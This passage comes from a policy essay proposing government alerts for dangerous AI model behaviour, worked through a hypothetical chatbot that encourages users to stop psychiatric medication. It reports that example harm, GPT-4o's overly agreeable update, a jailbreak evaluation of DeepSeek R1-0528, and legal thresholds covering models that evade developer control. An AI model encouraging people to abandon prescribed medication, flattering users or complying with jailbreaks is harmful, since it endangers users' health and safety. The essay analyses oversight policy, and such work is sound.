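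Only the developer can count how often the behaviour happens in real use, and counting is difficult even for the developer. Suppose an automated filter catches all 5,000 dangerous conversations each day but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 50 million or so. That adds about 50,000 false alarms, so only one flag in 11 is real. Reviewers could check a random 1,000 flags, find about 91 real cases and estimate the daily total to within roughly 20%. This would be accurate enough for an alert, though a real filter would also miss some cases.

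### When to publish, and how much

CISA has three conditions for listing a software flaw. For dangerous model behaviour, an agency could instead require that independent testers have reproduced the behaviour or the developer's records confirm it, that the behaviour could plausibly lead to serious harm, and that at least one group of people can act on the warning. Requiring confirmation would help prevent mistakes like the FDA's warning about green beans.

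A fixed rate would make a poor threshold for alerts because one session in 10,000 means 5,000 cases a day on a service with 50 million daily sessions but only one on a service with 10,000. Severity also matters, since an agency might reasonably ignore a rare spelling mistake, however many users see it, but act on a single confirmed case of a model giving working instructions for a biological weapon.

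Security researchers often give a software maker time to fix a flaw before disclosing the flaw publicly, and Google's Project Zero team made 90 days a familiar limit. In this example, waiting 90 days would allow 450,000 dangerous conversations. A developer that hosts its own model can usually act much sooner, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

The medication alert doesn't need a waiting period, because users can protect themselves immediately by asking a doctor, and a general description of the behaviour gives criminals nothing useful. But publishing a jailbreak (a request worded to get around a model's safety training) that produces weapon instructions could help attackers, particularly if it also works on other companies' models or on open-weight copies that nobody can correct.

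In such cases, an agency could publish the type of danger, the affected versions and the measured failure rate, but give the exact wording only to developers and vetted testers. Other researchers then couldn't check the agency's work. The agency could reduce this problem by having a second laboratory repeat the test and by releasing more detail once the danger has passed.

### Naming the behaviour and the versions

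A CVE number lets a company check its machines for one particular flaw, but a model's public name may cover many versions. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o dangerously agreeable without changing its name. The same model can also behave differently in two products if their system prompts, filters or tools differ.

An alert therefore needs one permanent number for the behaviour and a list of affected versions that the agency can add to. Developers often let business customers stay on a dated version of a model so that an update doesn't disrupt their products. In the example, the mental health app could still be running the faulty version weeks after the developer had corrected its own chatbot.

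Open-weight files are easier to identify. Anyone can calculate a file's hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the one in the alert. But people often train a downloaded model further, and the altered copy has a different hash even if it has kept the dangerous behaviour. People running altered copies would need the test as well as the list.

CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, has published evaluations that name specific model versions and measure their behaviour. In September 2025, under its earlier name CAISI, it reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. R1-0528 is an open-weight model, so the finding also matters to people running their own copies. But the evaluation mainly compared Chinese and American models, and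 an alert would also have to explain who should do what, and by when.

### A remedy when there is no fix

Retraining a model can take a long time and may introduce new faults, as the GPT-4o update did. An agency should therefore first ask the developer for the quickest measure that reduces the danger, such as changing the system prompt, adding a filter, restoring an older version or switching off the affected feature. It should set a later deadline for a lasting fix.

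A filter that blocked every conversation about stopping medication would also block sensible advice to reduce a dose slowly under a doctor's supervision. Returning to an older version of the model could bring back faults that the newer one corrected. The agency should let the developer choose how to fix the problem, because the developer knows the system best, but it should specify the result it expects.

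The remedy also has to reach someone who can apply it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621, 2026), published in November, reports on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. Its list of areas that need more work includes clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users, but not public alerts. NIST also plans to update its cybersecurity response guidelines and look into monitoring, evidence and the sharing of incident information.

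In the NIST workshop slides *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) treat dangerous model behaviour as an incident. They distinguish attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse or malfunction, and their examples of malfunction include a model that encourages delusions or self-harm. They propose separate guidance for each type. The guidance on misuse and malfunction would focus on harm to national security and public safety, so it is unclear how much attention harm to individual users would get.

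### The finished alert

The agency could set out the medication alert as follows. The suggested deadlines run from publication and are realistic for a hosted model.

| Part of the alert | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Name | Behaviour 2027-001: encouragement to stop prescribed psychiatric medication |
| Affected versions | Two dated versions of the hosted model; the open-weight files with the listed hash; possibly altered copies |
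| Evidence | 30 failures in 300 long test conversations; about 5,000 cases a day according to the developer's records |
| Developer | Limit the behaviour within 24 hours and correct it within 14 days; keep the faulty version for testing; tell deployers and affected users |
| Deployer | Within three days, change to a safe version or add a tested filter; otherwise switch off conversations about medication |
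| People running open-weight copies | Run the test; replace the model or stop using it for health questions if it fails |
| User | Don't change medication on a chatbot's advice; ask a doctor or pharmacist promptly if you already have |
| Check | Repeat the test on day 14 and publish the result |
| Legal force | Advice, with any existing legal duty cited separately |

The developer's first deadline in the table is 24 hours because each extra day means another 5,000 dangerous conversations. Deployers have more time because they may need to test a different version with their own product.

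Telling affected users is hard because 50,000 of the 55,000 conversations the filter flags each day are false alarms. The developer could send everyone a short message saying that some replies about medication may have been unsafe. This would worry some people needlessly, but it would not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, and waiting for staff to read every conversation could take too long.

The alert sets a date for checking, which the FAA's fuel-switch bulletin did not. If testers ran 299 long conversations without a failure, they could be 95% confident that the failure rate in such conversations was below 1%. That would still allow up to 500 cases a day, so the agency might reasonably ask for about 3,000 conversations, which would lower the limit to 50 a day. The agency should repeat the test when the developer releases a new version, since later training can undo a correction.

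### What existing law could do

The EU has the most developed powers. Under its AI Act, a scientific panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to ai-act-law.eu, the panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must contain the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the model's developer.

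The European Commission has recruited 60 experts to the panel. Because an alert could have serious consequences for a provider, the Commission's rules say it needs the support of at least a simple majority of members, which would be 31 votes if all 60 seats were filled (European Commission, 2025). The rules also provide for a secure channel through which the panel can send its evidence.

The scientific panel's alerts go to the European Commission rather than to the public. Their main use is to start an inquiry. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert lets the Commission request information and documents from the provider, and that panel members may evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Recital 163*, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents the panel needs for its own work.

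This could solve one of the hardest problems in the example, getting the developer's records. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It could publish the medication warning as advice and use these powers if the developer did nothing. It would first have to show that the behaviour was a systemic risk and not just a dangerous fault in one product. The number of people affected would help its case.

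The table compares the Act's reporting duty with the laws in California and New York.

| Law | Who reports what | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable models report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
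| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers report safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU code gives companies ten days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to health, with shorter limits for serious cybersecurity breaches (five days) and critical infrastructure (two). In the example, there would be 75,000 more conversations in those 15 days before anyone had to tell the AI Office, so deadlines written for single incidents are slow for a fault that repeats thousands of times a day.

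California's SB 53 would probably not cover the example. The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. Bad medical advice to many separate users does not fit this description, even if the total harm becomes very large. New York's law has a similar focus.

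SB 53 supplies one useful part of an alert system by requiring California's Office of Emergency Services to take reports from the public as well as from developers. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office publishes only an anonymised annual summary, which would be little help to a family trying to find out whether a particular chatbot is safe.

For products such as talking toys, the CPSC could use its ordinary powers. Its staff wrote in 2021 that no statute specifically authorised it to regulate AI, but that consumer products containing AI were within its authority. A chatbot on a website is a harder case, because the agency might first have to argue that the chatbot is a consumer product. In the United States, the medication alert would therefore be mostly advice, backed by the consumer protection powers of the FTC and state attorneys general.

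### Bills before Congress

Congress had three major bills on frontier AI in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power | Main limitation for alerts |
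| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards and emergency orders to halt a model | Most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release | Rare faults may appear only after release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

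The SAFE AI Act would do most to support an alert system. It would require developers to report incidents and would add civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators inside a company could check its estimate of 5,000 cases a day. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, but this might not help in the example, where the user is the person injured.

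Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. Alerts would still be needed after a model was approved for release, because an evaluator who ran 3,000 ordinary sessions would have a 26% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions.

The FRONTIER Act has changed since Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in July with Democratic support. The original version would have set uniform national standards for audits and incident reporting to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with support from both parties.

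The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). An agency could then request a shutdown knowing that the developer could carry it out. That assurance would not cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

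Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. This high threshold makes sense for blocking a model, because wrongly blocking one would be very expensive. It would be much too high for publishing a warning, and the medication example would never meet it.

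None of these proposals is likely to become law soon. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. Even if a new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on its first day, most of its measures would not begin until July 2028.

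### Alerts as a substitute for rules

A government that can issue a warning may feel less pressure to pass a law. Gellhorn had this worry about agencies in 1973, and American AI policy now gives some reason for it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House announced an executive order and an accord with industry in September 2026, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

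The objection is persuasive where a company has little reason to cooperate. In Tenerife, fentanyl use fell only after binding controls followed the warning, and X's main restrictions on Grok came after governments began blocking it. An alert is still useful in the meantime, because a law can take years and 5,000 cases occur each day in the example. The check on day 14 would also create a public record of whether advice had worked. If the developer failed it, legislators would have better evidence for a rule than scattered news stories provide.

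### Too many alerts

Too many alerts can also overwhelm readers, as seems to have happened with software flaws in 2025. The problem could be worse with AI models, because people can get odd or unpleasant replies from any of them. An agency that published every confirmed fault would soon cause the "notice saturation" that Gellhorn saw in car recalls.

The agency can avoid much of this by sending most reports only to the developer. Deployers could receive a list that their software reads automatically, like CISA's catalog. The public should hear about a fault only when they can do something useful, such as checking medical advice with a doctor. The agency should also close alerts once a model passes its test, so old warnings don't pile up.

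This would not help much with a model that develops many serious faults at once. In that case, the agency should either advise people to stop using the model or seek an order against it, instead of issuing a separate alert for each fault.

### Access and staff

An agency with few experts may struggle to reproduce a fault or to challenge a developer's account of it. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the new task force was short of expertise and had difficulties with partnerships, and that CISA appeared to have no role in it. CISA did help write the voluntary practices published 11 days later.

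An agency would need fewer staff to reproduce a fault than to find its trigger. Once someone knows that the dangerous advice appears in long conversations about side effects, a small team could hold 29 such conversations with the public chatbot in a day. The agency would need the developer's records to measure how often the fault occurs, or to study a model that isn't yet public.

Independent evaluators could do some of this work. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rule would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. An agency could reduce this problem by assigning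 the evaluators itself and repeating some of their tests.

### Pressure over what a model says

In the United States, an official who presses a company to change a chatbot's replies may also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, even if the company faces no formal penalty for refusing. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of "objectionable" publications. The commission could only advise, but its notices mentioned possible prosecution and police officers visited afterwards, so distributors stopped selling the books.

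The Court returned to the issue in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). In 2018 Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had issued guidance encouraging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risks of doing business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also told the insurer Lloyd's she would overlook some legal violations if it stopped working with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that these allegations, if true, amounted to unconstitutional coercion. They said officials may criticise a group and enforce valid laws, but may not threaten enforcement to suppress speech they dislike.

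Courts have not settled how far this protects an AI model's output. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing the Florida family's case against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's replies were speech. Another court could decide differently, and users may have their own right to receive what a chatbot writes.

The medication alert would be fairly safe because it describes a measured danger to health and how to avoid it. An alert about a chatbot's political answers would be much riskier. India's 2024 advisory followed Gemini's reply to a question about the prime minister, which shows how easily official concern about "unreliable" AI can overlap with a government's dislike of criticism.

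An agency could limit its legal risk by deciding in advance which harms its alerts will cover, such as injury, fraud and child sexual abuse, and refusing to issue alerts about opinions. If it believes a developer has broken the law, it should cite the law and bring a case, without hinting in the alert at unrelated penalties. It should also avoid privately asking app stores or payment companies to drop a lawful chatbot. Such a request would be indirect pressure, like Vullo's alleged offer to Lloyd's, and would leave the developer with no public decision to challenge.
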